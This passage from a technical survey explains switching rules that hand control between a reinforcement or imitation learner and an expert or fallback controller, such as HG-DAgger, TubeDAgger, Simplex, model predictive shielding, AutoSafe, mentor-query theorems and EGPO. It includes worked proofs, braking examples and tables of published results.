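In HG-DAgger, the imitation method from Kelly and colleagues, a human expert decides who acts, rather than a coin toss. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The algorithm records only the expert's actions during these recoveries, so the expert has full control of the car whenever a label is collected.

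In the experiments, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each learner began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The researchers also used a real car, with simulated obstacles and a separate safety driver. In the real car's test drives, the learner trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The learner trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while the one trained with behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to establish which method is safest.

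Letting the human expert decide when to take over requires no model of danger, but it depends on the expert's attention and reaction time. If the expert hesitates for one second, a car moving at 5 metres per second travels another 5 metres. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger, which uses this rule, unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

Kelly and colleagues also used the human interventions to set a limit for an automatic test of the learner's doubt. The learner is an ensemble of networks, and its doubt is the spread of their proposed actions. The limit is the average doubt at the last quarter of the interventions. In simulation, the finished learner had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below this limit and 7.5 when it started above it, so doubt helped predict danger. Kelly and colleagues used the limit only to assess the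 finished learner in these experiments and left its use as a switching rule to future work.

### Distance to danger

TubeDAgger replaces LazyDAgger's doubt model with a map of where the expert normally goes. Before training, Lemmel and colleagues run the expert from many starting points and enclose the states it reaches at each time step in an ellipsoid. Together these ellipsoids form a tube. If $c_t$ is the centre at time $t$, $r_t$ the radius and $A_t$ a matrix that describes the shape, the relative distance from the centre is

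$$d_t = \frac{\left\| A_t (s_t - c_t) \right\|_2}{r_t}.$$

The expert takes over when $d_t$ exceeds an upper limit and returns control when it falls below a lower one. If the limits are 0.8 and 0.5 and the tube extends 2 metres from its centre, the expert takes over beyond 1.6 metres from the centre and returns control within 1 metre. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays near the centre.

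This rule is strict because the tube and limits stay the same throughout training. But the tube measures distance from the expert's usual path. That distance indicates danger only if the designers check that the tube contains no unsafe states, and TubeDAgger treats this check as optional. Lemmel and colleagues built their tubes for a confidence level of only 80%, and nothing guarantees that the expert can recover from every state in which it takes over.

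The table shows the average number of changes of control before the learner solved each simulated task, and the median reward of the finished learner. Each figure comes from five runs.

| Task | Changes: LazyDAgger / TubeDAgger | Reward: LazyDAgger / TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 242 / 187 | 8,013 / 7,740 |
| Half-cheetah | 536 / 84 | 10,197 / 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 / 0 | 8,651 / 9,360 |
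| Pendulum | 1,426 / 32 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

TubeDAgger greatly reduced switching on three of the four tasks, but lowered the reward on the half-cheetah by about 10%. Its performance can depend on the chosen limits, although Lemmel and colleagues say that it needs no tuning for each environment. In their tests with a tube built from observations alone, the half-cheetah scored about 7,300 with limits of 0.5 and 0.8, and $-340$ with limits of 0.9 and 1. The method also requires a measure of how far the system has progressed through the task, because the tube changes with time. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method reduces to behavioural cloning, while a tube that is too wide ends the learner's corrections too early.

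Daoudi and colleagues use a strict rule to switch between an off-policy learner and a local guide, an expert controller that is reliable only in part of the state space, such as an emergency procedure near a boundary. The designers supply a confidence function $\lambda(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the guide acts wherever $\lambda(s)$ reaches a set threshold. The critic's target must then use the combined policy's action. Otherwise, it would rely on values for learner actions never executed in the guide's region, which causes extrapolation error.

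A guide that always acts in its own region also limits performance there. Daoudi and colleagues therefore add a small learned correction to its action:

$$a = a^E + k\,\xi(s, a^E), \qquad -\Phi \le \xi \le \Phi.$$

They call this noisy switching, although the correction changes the action rather than the switch. The factor $k$ starts at 0 in the safety experiments and gradually rises to 1. With $\Phi = 0.1$, if an emergency procedure sets the brake command to $-0.8$, the executed command always stays between $-0.9$ and $-0.7$.

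The researchers compared this with SAC alone and with a learner that used the guide only through an imitation term in its actor's loss, on three simulated tasks with forbidden areas. A score of 1 means performing as well as the best observed learner throughout training.

| Task | SAC alone | Imitation term | Guide acts | Guide acts with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
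| Point robot, circle | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | $-0.29$ | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

With the imitation term, most settings led to violations early in training. Daoudi and colleagues report that when the guide could act, the learner stayed safe throughout, provided that $\Phi$ was small enough. Both methods used the same expert knowledge, one in the loss and the other in the switch, but only the switch reliably protected the system. The evidence comes from five runs per method on simple tasks where the designers already knew where the guide should take over. Specifying that region would be much harder on a complex machine.

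### Estimated value

In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024), a DDPG learner trains in shadow mode while an existing controller handles most of the work. The learner takes over only where it expects to earn a higher reward, and the two remain together after training. Gassert and Althoff tested two rules for making this choice:

- **A decision output.** The learner produces an extra number between 0 and 1 along with its action, and acts if that number exceeds a limit. Training adjusts this output to increase reward, so the rule is learned.
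- **A comparison of values.** The learner acts if $Q(s, a^L) > Q(s, a^E)$, which is a fixed test on a learned quantity. IBRL makes the same comparison between its learner and its imitation policy.

In the test task, a point had to reach a goal in a square field. The existing controller moved straight towards the goal and got stuck behind obstacles. DDPG alone never learned the task from a sparse reward. With either rule, the combined policy outperformed the controller, although the controller chose over 90% of the actions. The learner acted mainly behind the obstacle, where the controller alone got stuck.

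With the decision output and a sparse reward, the learner at first let the controller choose every action and never explored better ones. A penalty for proposing actions far from those of the controller solved this. The value comparison worked without the penalty but performed slightly worse.

It also gave the learner more control early in training, when the critic was still close to its random starting values. For safety, the learner should have the least control while it is untrained. The experiment could not show any harm from this early control, because a point that would have hit an obstacle stayed where it was.

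### Uncertainty

A learner can also hand over control when it is uncertain. EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues, 2018), an imitation learning method, lets the learner act only when its uncertainty, measured by the spread of an ensemble's actions, is below a fixed limit. The limit is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how large the spread will be or how fast it will shrink.

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, adapt the limit to the data. Their off-policy learner controls a car's speed at simulated intersections without traffic lights, and predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value. It measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of experience, by the disagreement within an ensemble. It measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from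 the situation itself, such as a hidden side road, by the spread among the worse predicted returns of the intended action.

The expert is the simulator's traffic controller, which can see every vehicle. It takes over when either of the two uncertainties exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. A takeover lasts several steps so that the data contain whole manoeuvres, and a cooldown then blocks further requests. A budget limits advice to part of the training. An optional rule ends a takeover early if the learner's action probably has a higher cautious estimate of return than the expert's.

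The table gives the trained learner's success rates when it drives without the expert at intersections it had not seen. Traffic density is relative to the maximum.

| Training | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67% | 55% |
| Takeovers and cooldowns of 1 step, 50% budget | 67% | 53% |
| Takeovers and cooldowns of 5 steps, 50% budget | 74% | 61% |
| Takeovers and cooldowns of 5 steps, 75% budget | 64% | 47% |

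Longer expert takeovers helped, but too much advice made the learner perform worse than it did without an expert. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points), and the study used only three training seeds.

Abouelazm and colleagues present the method as safer exploration, but these results measure the finished learner and don't include a count of collisions during training. The rule also lets the learner act during a cooldown or after the budget runs out, however uncertain it is, which a strict condition would not allow. The percentile threshold is also relative, so at the 90th percentile each test triggers on about one step in ten when uncertainty is steady, whether the learner is competent or dangerous in almost every situation.

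### The rules compared

The last column gives each rule's purpose, which may differ from what its experiments showed. "Fixed test" means a fixed test on a learned quantity.

| Rule | Type | What it needs to know | Learner | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Schedule with a coin toss | The expert's action in every visited state | Imitation | Better learning |
| Jump-start RL | Schedule | The handover step | Off-policy | Faster learning |
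| SafeDAgger | Learned | A prediction of disagreement | Imitation | Safety and less expert work |
| LazyDAgger | Learned | The same prediction and two limits | Imitation | Fewer changes of control |
| EGPO | Strict | How probable the expert finds the learner's action | Off-policy | Safety |
| HG-DAgger | Human judgement | What an attentive person can see | Imitation | Safety and better labels |
| TubeDAgger | Strict | The expert's usual path and the time within the task | Imitation | Safety and fewer changes of control |
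| Local guides | Strict | Where the guide is reliable | Off-policy | Safety or faster learning, depending on the guide |
| Simplex | Strict | Which states are recoverable | Any | Safety |
| Shadow mode, decision output | Learned | Rewards from earlier decisions | Off-policy | Learning at low cost |
| Shadow mode, value comparison | Fixed test | The critic's value for both actions | Off-policy | Learning at low cost |
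| IBRL | Fixed test | The critic's value for both actions | Off-policy | Faster learning |
| EDGE | Fixed test with a coin toss | Cautious value estimates from several critics | Off-policy | Better learning |
| EnsembleDAgger | Fixed test | The spread of an ensemble's actions | Imitation | Safety |
| Uncertainty-triggered advice | Learned | Present and recent uncertainty | Off-policy | Safety and faster learning |

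## What can be proved about a strict switching condition?

A strict switching condition can rule out failure, even while the learner's network still has its random starting weights. The proof requires a fallback controller, which is an expert that can bring the system back to safety, and a reliable prediction of where each action could lead.

### The recoverability theorem

Let $\text{Next}(s,a)$ be the set of all states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, including the effects of any disturbance. Let $R$ be a set of states with two properties:

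1. No state in $R$ is a failure.
2. In any state in $R$, the fallback controller's action $a^E$ leads only to states in $R$, so that $\text{Next}(s, a^E) \subseteq R$.

Every state in such a set $R$ is recoverable, because the fallback controller can avoid failure from there forever. Under the switching rule, the learner acts at each step only if $\text{Next}(s, a^L) \subseteq R$, and otherwise the fallback controller acts. According to the theorem, a system that starts in $R$ never fails.

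The proof is by induction. The first state is in $R$ by assumption. Suppose the state at step $t$ is in $R$. If the learner acts, the rule guarantees that every possible next state is in $R$. If the fallback controller acts, property 2 guarantees that the next state is in $R$. In both cases, the state at step $t+1$ is in $R$. The system therefore stays in $R$ at every step, and by property 1 it never fails.

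The proof doesn't refer to the learner's policy, critic or replay buffer, so a DDPG agent with wildly wrong value estimates is as safe as a fully trained one, provided the rule checks the action after the algorithm adds exploration noise. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the same two properties. The theorem doesn't apply to learned shields such as RECREG, whose test can be wrong, or to EGPO, whose bound depends on the probability the expert assigns to the learner's action.

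The theorem also says nothing about progress on the task. A rule that never lets the learner act would satisfy it too.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall and the system chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The learner can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed of $v$, the fallback controller needs $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$ metres to stop the car. If stopping exactly at the wall counts as safe, the set $R$ therefore contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/10$.

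Property 1 holds because the distance cannot be negative in $R$. For property 2, consider one step of braking. The car covers $0.1v - 0.025$ metres, and its speed falls by 0.5 m/s, so the stopping distance becomes

$$\frac{(v-0.5)^2}{10} = \frac{v^2}{10} - (0.1v - 0.025).$$

The distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the car can still stop in time. Once it has stopped, the brakes hold it there.

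At 10 m/s, the learner's most dangerous action is to accelerate fully. In one step, the car would cover $10 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 1.01$ metres and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs $10.2^2/10 = 10.404$ metres to stop. The learner may therefore act only if the wall is at least $1.01 + 10.404 = 11.414$ metres away.

This rule depends only on the state, but a rule that also depends on the proposed action can be less restrictive. Coasting for one step requires only $1 + 10 = 11$ metres, so at 11.2 metres the learner may coast but not accelerate. The distance the state-only rule requires rises steeply with speed, to 94.2 metres at 30 m/s.

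Now suppose the brakes are 10% weaker than the engineers assumed and achieve only 4.5 m/s². At 11.414 metres from the wall, the learner passes the test and accelerates. The car is then 10.404 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s, and the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The car needs $10.2^2/9 = 11.56$ metres to stop, so it hits the wall at $\sqrt{10.2^2 - 9 \times 10.404} \approx 3.2$ m/s.

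The switching rule worked as designed, but property 2 was false, and training cannot make up for a wrong bound. The engineers could have allowed for braking anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² and used the weakest value, which gives a limit of $1.01 + 11.56 = 12.57$ metres. The guarantee would then hold for every car in that range.

### Simplex

A single formula describes the car's recoverable states, but for most machines engineers have to compute them. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, does this before the machine starts. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, whose co-authors include Sha, construct it as follows:

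1. Approximate the machine by a linear model, $\dot{s} = As + Ba$.
2. Find a linear fallback controller $a = Fs$ and a matrix $P$ such that the quantity $s^\top P s$ never increases while the fallback controller acts.
3. Among all such solutions, choose the one with the largest ellipsoid $s^\top P s \le 1$ that still fits within the limits on the machine's state and motors.

Under the fallback controller, $s^\top P s$ cannot increase, so a state inside the ellipsoid stays inside, and the ellipsoid serves as the set $R$. The safety margin is $\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s$, which is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. The learner acts while $\Delta(s)$ is above a threshold $\Delta_{\min}$, and the fallback controller acts otherwise. This test takes almost no computing time, which suits fast machines.

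The theorem needs every possible next state to be in $R$, but the test checks only the present state, so the threshold $\Delta_{\min}$ must be at least as large as the most the margin can fall in one step. If the learner can reduce the margin by at most 0.1 in one step, then $\Delta_{\min} = 0.1$ is enough. With $\Delta_{\min} = 0$, the learner keeps control until the machine reaches the edge of $R$, and a bad action may take it outside before the switch happens. The proof also depends on a linear model. Cao and colleagues split the machine's behaviour into a known linear part and an unknown remainder, and compute $F$ and $P$ from the linear part alone, so the proof holds on the real machine only if the remainder is small enough.

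### Shielding and model predictive shielding

Shielding is a broader term for overriding a learned policy whenever it would make the system unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a standard version in which engineers prove before operation that the backup policy is safe. This may require checking the policy from every state, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of state variables grows. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for the car, 100 million for a machine with four variables and $10^{24}$ for one with twelve. If obstacle positions can change, they become additional variables.

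Bastani's alternative, model predictive shielding, checks only the state that the learner is about to enter. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It simulates the learner's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated machine reaches a known safe set without failing on the way, the learner may act. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

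The known safe set contains states near an equilibrium, such as a parked car or a robot standing upright. A simple controller holds the machine there, and only this controller needs a proof in advance. The policy that brings the machine back to equilibrium can be any policy, even one trained by reinforcement learning, because the algorithm simulates it before relying on it. If that policy is poor, the simulated recovery fails more often and the learner gets less control, but the machine stays safe.

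A short simulation has the same effect. The car needs 21 steps of braking to stop from 10.2 m/s. With $N = 10$, the simulation ends before the car has stopped, so the switching condition takes control away from the learner even far from the wall.

Bastani's proof applies the induction above to a machine that starts in the known safe set and whose behaviour is deterministic and fully known. He tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded policy remained safe throughout. This supports the claim that safety doesn't depend on the learner's competence. But Bastani computed the known safe set using an approximate formula for the cart's motion, so, as he acknowledges,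 the theorem no longer strictly applies. The experiment also tested a trained policy, so it did not measure safety during learning.

Later versions relax the need for a perfect model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to machines with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the model from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The simulation then tracks a region that should contain the true state with high probability, rather than a single path. This makes the guarantee probabilistic, so the risk it allows adds up over a long run.

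The table compares what each approach needs for its proof.

| Method | When it checks safety | Model | Allowance for error | Proof needed for the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Before operation | Linear | A bound on the neglected part, and a margin for one step by the learner | It keeps the state inside the ellipsoid |
| Shielding in advance | Before operation | Complete, including obstacles | A model that covers every possible behaviour | It is safe wherever it may take over |
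| Model predictive shielding | At each step | An accurate simulator | None in the basic version | It is safe near equilibrium |
| Shielding with a Gaussian process | At each step | Learned from data | Regions that contain the true state with high probability | It is safe within a certified region |

### AutoSafe blends the two actions

An abrupt switch protects the machine but can disrupt learning. When the fallback controller takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the learner's output, so the actor learns little about how to avoid the next takeover. If the critic trains on the learner's proposed actions, its training data also contains many different proposals that lead to the same result.

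AutoSafe, the method that Cao and colleagues introduce, trains SAC with a gradual transition instead. The executed action is a weighted average of the two:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a^L + \lambda\,a^E, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\tilde\Delta)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

Here $\tilde\Delta$ is the safety margin rescaled to between 0 and 1. The sharpness $p$, which the learner adjusts between 1 and 25 during training, determines how late the fallback controller steps in. The table gives the controller's weight $\lambda$ for three values of $p$.

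| Margin | $p = 1$ | $p = 5$ | $p = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Blending also reduces exploration noise near the edge. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the noise has 40% of its usual standard deviation. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's slope still reaches the actor, but more weakly.

The formal protection comes from the last row of the table. When the monitor detects that the margin has run out, AutoSafe sets $\lambda = 1$ and the fallback controller acts alone. This strict condition has whatever guarantee the underlying Simplex design has. Cao and colleagues do not prove that the blended actions before that point keep the machine recoverable. They derive the general shape of $\lambda$ from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action, but they assume that the margin changes roughly in proportion as one action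 moves towards the other. That can be false, for example when the learner would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback controller would pass it on the right, because the average of the two actions may steer the machine straight into it.

The experiments compared AutoSafe with SAC alone and with a Simplex version of SAC that switches abruptly, using five random seeds. Each cell gives the average return and average number of safety violations.

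| Task | SAC | SAC with Simplex | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 / 74.4 | 384.5 / 0 | 477.7 / 0 |
| Blood glucose control | $-155.0$ / 24.4 | $-124.0$ / 0 | $-131.2$ / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 / 1,896 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe's clearest advantage was on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, its lead over Simplex was small compared with the variation between seeds (a standard deviation of 758), and for glucose control Simplex scored slightly higher.

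At least one assumption of the theorem must have failed on the quadrotor, because Simplex had 50 violations there and would have had none with a valid model and a sufficient margin. AutoSafe used the same ellipsoid and fallback controller, so its zero violations are an experimental result, not evidence that the certificate was valid. The figures for the two robots come from runs with $\Delta_{\min} = 0.5$. At $\Delta_{\min} = 0$, AutoSafe also averaged one violation on each robot.

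Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart-pole in three runs, with the policy running on a small onboard computer 50 times a second. They report that the cart-pole operated safely while its performance improved, and that the fallback controller's weight fell over time.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Without a model of the machine, the learner cannot predict whether an action leads to a recoverable state. It also cannot safely find out by trying, because an untried action might be excellent or fatal. A second line of theory therefore lets the learner ask an expert, called a mentor, what to do instead of relying on prediction, but deciding when to ask is difficult.

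*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that faces $T$ situations in turn and can ask a mentor for help. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the probability that action $y$ in situation $x$ avoids a catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. The learner never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps minus its own.

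Their central assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's advice in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. If $L = 1$ and two situations are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's advice for the first situation in the second adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

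Plaut and colleagues prove that under this assumption alone, a learner that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would. Their construction divides the range from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It can only guess in the 9,000 or more sections where it never asks. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is only about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

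The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Formally, the class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated. The learner keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and checks them against the mentor at random steps. On the remaining steps, the learner uses a candidate to select an action, then finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor gave that action. If that situation is within a fixed distance, the learner takes the action; otherwise, the mentor decides.

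The random checks keep mistakes rare, and the distance limit keeps each mistake cheap. For situations described by $n$ numbers, the limit is $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ and the expected regret is at most of order

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class and $\sigma$ how evenly the situations are spread. The number of questions grows at most as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from similar factors. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero as the run gets longer.

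The table shows how slowly this happens. Its values are the powers of $T$ for a million steps, without the constants and logarithms, so they are not actual probabilities.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret term | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 4 (as for a cart-pole) | 0.22 | 46% |
| 12 (as for a quadrotor) | 0.58 | 76% |

The mentor has to follow a fixed policy and answer every question, but doesn't have to be perfect. If the mentor has a 5% chance of catastrophe, a learner that matches it will have about a 5% chance too. The limit on distance is fixed for a given run length, but the set of familiar situations grows with each answer. The learner can therefore ask about a situation early in training but not when it meets the same situation later, which a strict condition would not allow.

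The 2024 theorem covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to ordinary reward in Markov decision processes where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the system. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the number of questions has the same exponent. The proof uses the fact that a permanent mistake can lose at most the reward of all the remaining steps, so a shrinking risk of such mistakes, multiplied by $T$, gives a loss that grows more slowly than $T$.

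Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and their bounds are barely better than linear when $n$ is large. The result still shows that safe learning without a model or resets is possible in principle.

### Pessimistic agents and delegation

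Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the learner cautious in a different way. Their agent considers a countable set of possible worlds that must include the true one, and assigns each world a probability that it updates from experience. It then takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those worlds.

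Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A bold policy is worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in these worlds, and a careful policy is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the agent considers only the first world and chooses the bold policy. At $\beta = 0.85$, it considers the first two and chooses the careful policy, because its worst value in them is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the bold policy.

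To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one possible world and one possible mentor policy according to their current probabilities. It defers if that policy would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random positive amount. In the example, where the worst-case value is 0.5, if the sampled policy is worth 0.8 and the random amount is 0.1, the agent defers because 0.8 is greater than $0.5 + 0.1$. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

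Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. For safety, they prove that for any event in a chosen class, a high enough $\beta$ ensures with probability at least $1 - \delta$ that the agent never causes the event if it has never happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance.

The mentor's policy only has to belong to a countable set of policies that the agent considers possible, and the mentor may be suboptimal. But the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing the event, and after that happens, the agent's caution about unprecedented events no longer applies to it. The results also give no rate for how quickly the agent stops deferring, and the exact calculation is generally intractable.

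Kosoy's 2019 work on delegative reinforcement learning gives a regret bound in a more restricted setting. According to the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent chooses among a finite number of hypotheses about a world with finitely many states. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. This requirement is much stronger than the one in Plaut and colleagues' theorems, where the learner only tries to match the mentor, but it lets the agent eventually do better than the mentor and approach the best possible reward. The regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, and the average regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

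### The cost of caution

A cautious condition keeps the learner out of states it would need to learn from. Suppose the car's brakes achieve 5.5 m/s², 10% more than assumed. At 10 m/s, full acceleration would be safe from 10.47 metres, but the rule still forbids it below 11.414 metres. The learner never accelerates between those distances, so its buffer contains no evidence that accelerating there would be safe. The buffer also contains the fallback controller's transitions, but they show only braking.

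In Bastani's cart-pole experiment, the shielded policy earned less reward than the learner alone in runs of the usual length. A version without a recovery policy earned the least, because the cart could never leave the small region that Bastani had proved safe. The learner itself can also be too cautious. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

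Cao and colleagues varied AutoSafe's threshold from 0, where the fallback controller takes over completely only at the edge of the ellipsoid, to 1, where it always acts. Each cell gives the average return and average number of violations.

| $\Delta_{\min}$ | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 477.7 / 0 | 498.0 / 1.0 | 3,484.7 / 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 476.6 / 0 | 564.0 / 0.2 | 2,549.6 / 0.6 |
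| 0.5 | 475.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 469.4 / 0 | 693.8 / 0 | 1,479.2 / 0 |
| 1 | 304.3 / 0 | 9.9 / 0 | 1,416.6 / 0 |

On the four-legged robot, eliminating an average of one violation reduced the return by 42%. Moderate caution barely reduced the return on the cart-pole and increased it by about half on the quadrotor. The effect of caution on the return therefore depends on whether the machine has to go near its limits to perform well.

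The effect of an abrupt switch also depends on whether the fallback controller and the learner have the same goal. In another cart-pole test, the fallback controller steered towards the centre of the track, while the learner's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With an abrupt switch and a target 0.1 or 0.2 metres away, the frequency of takeovers stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error rose sharply. Cao and colleagues suspect extrapolation error, since the critic had to estimate the value of actions that the switch kept preventing. AutoSafe continued to reduce the fallback controller's share of control in the same test.

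One option is to keep the condition and improve the fallback controller. Better brakes make more states recoverable, and in Bastani's experiment a trained recovery policy gave the learner much more freedom without weakening the proof. Another option is to improve the model. If the engineers had measured the car's stronger brakes, they could have lowered the limit by nearly a metre. But taking such measurements near the limits of the machine carries some of the risk the condition was meant to avoid.

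The mentor can also do the exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a Bayesian learner that leaves all exploration to a mentor and can learn to outperform that mentor, who may be far from optimal. An off-policy learner can train on whatever the mentor tries, but this helps only if the mentor explores. If the mentor always brakes early, the demonstrations provide no more evidence about late braking than the switching rule does.

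## What follows if the learner may act only when the expert would agree?

A condition based on recoverable states needs a model that predicts where each action could lead. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the expert's own policy instead. Its method, EGPO, lets the learner act only if the expert would be reasonably likely to choose the same action. Designers don't have to describe the dangerous states, because the rule relies on the expert to avoid them.

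### The agreement rule

The expert is a trained policy $\pi_E$ that gives a probability for every action, including actions it would hardly ever take. The learner proposes an action $a^L$, and the switch compares the expert's probability for that action with a threshold $\eta$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^L & \text{if } \pi_E(a^L \mid s_t) \ge \eta,\\ a^E \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

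Both $\pi_E$ and $\eta$ stay fixed throughout training, so this is a strict switching condition.

With continuous actions, $\pi_E$ is a probability density, and the rule allows larger deviations where the expert's actions vary more. Suppose the expert's steering follows a normal distribution and $\eta = 0.1$. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the learner may differ from the expert's average command by up to 0.27. If it is 0.02, as it might be on a narrow bridge, the learner may differ by only 0.065. SafeDAgger's limit on the difference is fixed, however much the expert's actions vary.

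But a density also depends on the units of the action. A steering command with a density of 2 on a scale from $-1$ to 1 has a density of only 0.067 on a scale from $-30$ to 30 degrees. With $\eta = 0.1$, the command passes on the first scale and fails on the second, although the car would turn by the same amount.

### The bound on failures during training

Let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ in state $s$ leads directly to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues assume that the expert's action is unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon$ in every state:

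$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)}\, I(s,a) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s.$$

They measure the risk of training by the expected discounted number of failures, $\hat V = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t I(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the executed action. Their Theorem 1 gives the bound

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,K'_\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

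Here $K'_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the rule accepts in any state. If the action is a single command between 0 and 1 and the rule accepts every value in that range, $K'_\eta = 1$.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $K'_\eta = 1$, the bound is $0.1 + 1 + 9.9 = 11$ failures. The expert acting alone would have at most 0.1, and a system that failed at every step would have 100. The theorem therefore allows 110 times the expert's risk, or a failure on about one step in nine. If the first failure ends the run, the count can never exceed 1, so a bound of 11 gives no information. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the bound rises to 1,010, more than the 1,000 failures of a system that always fails.

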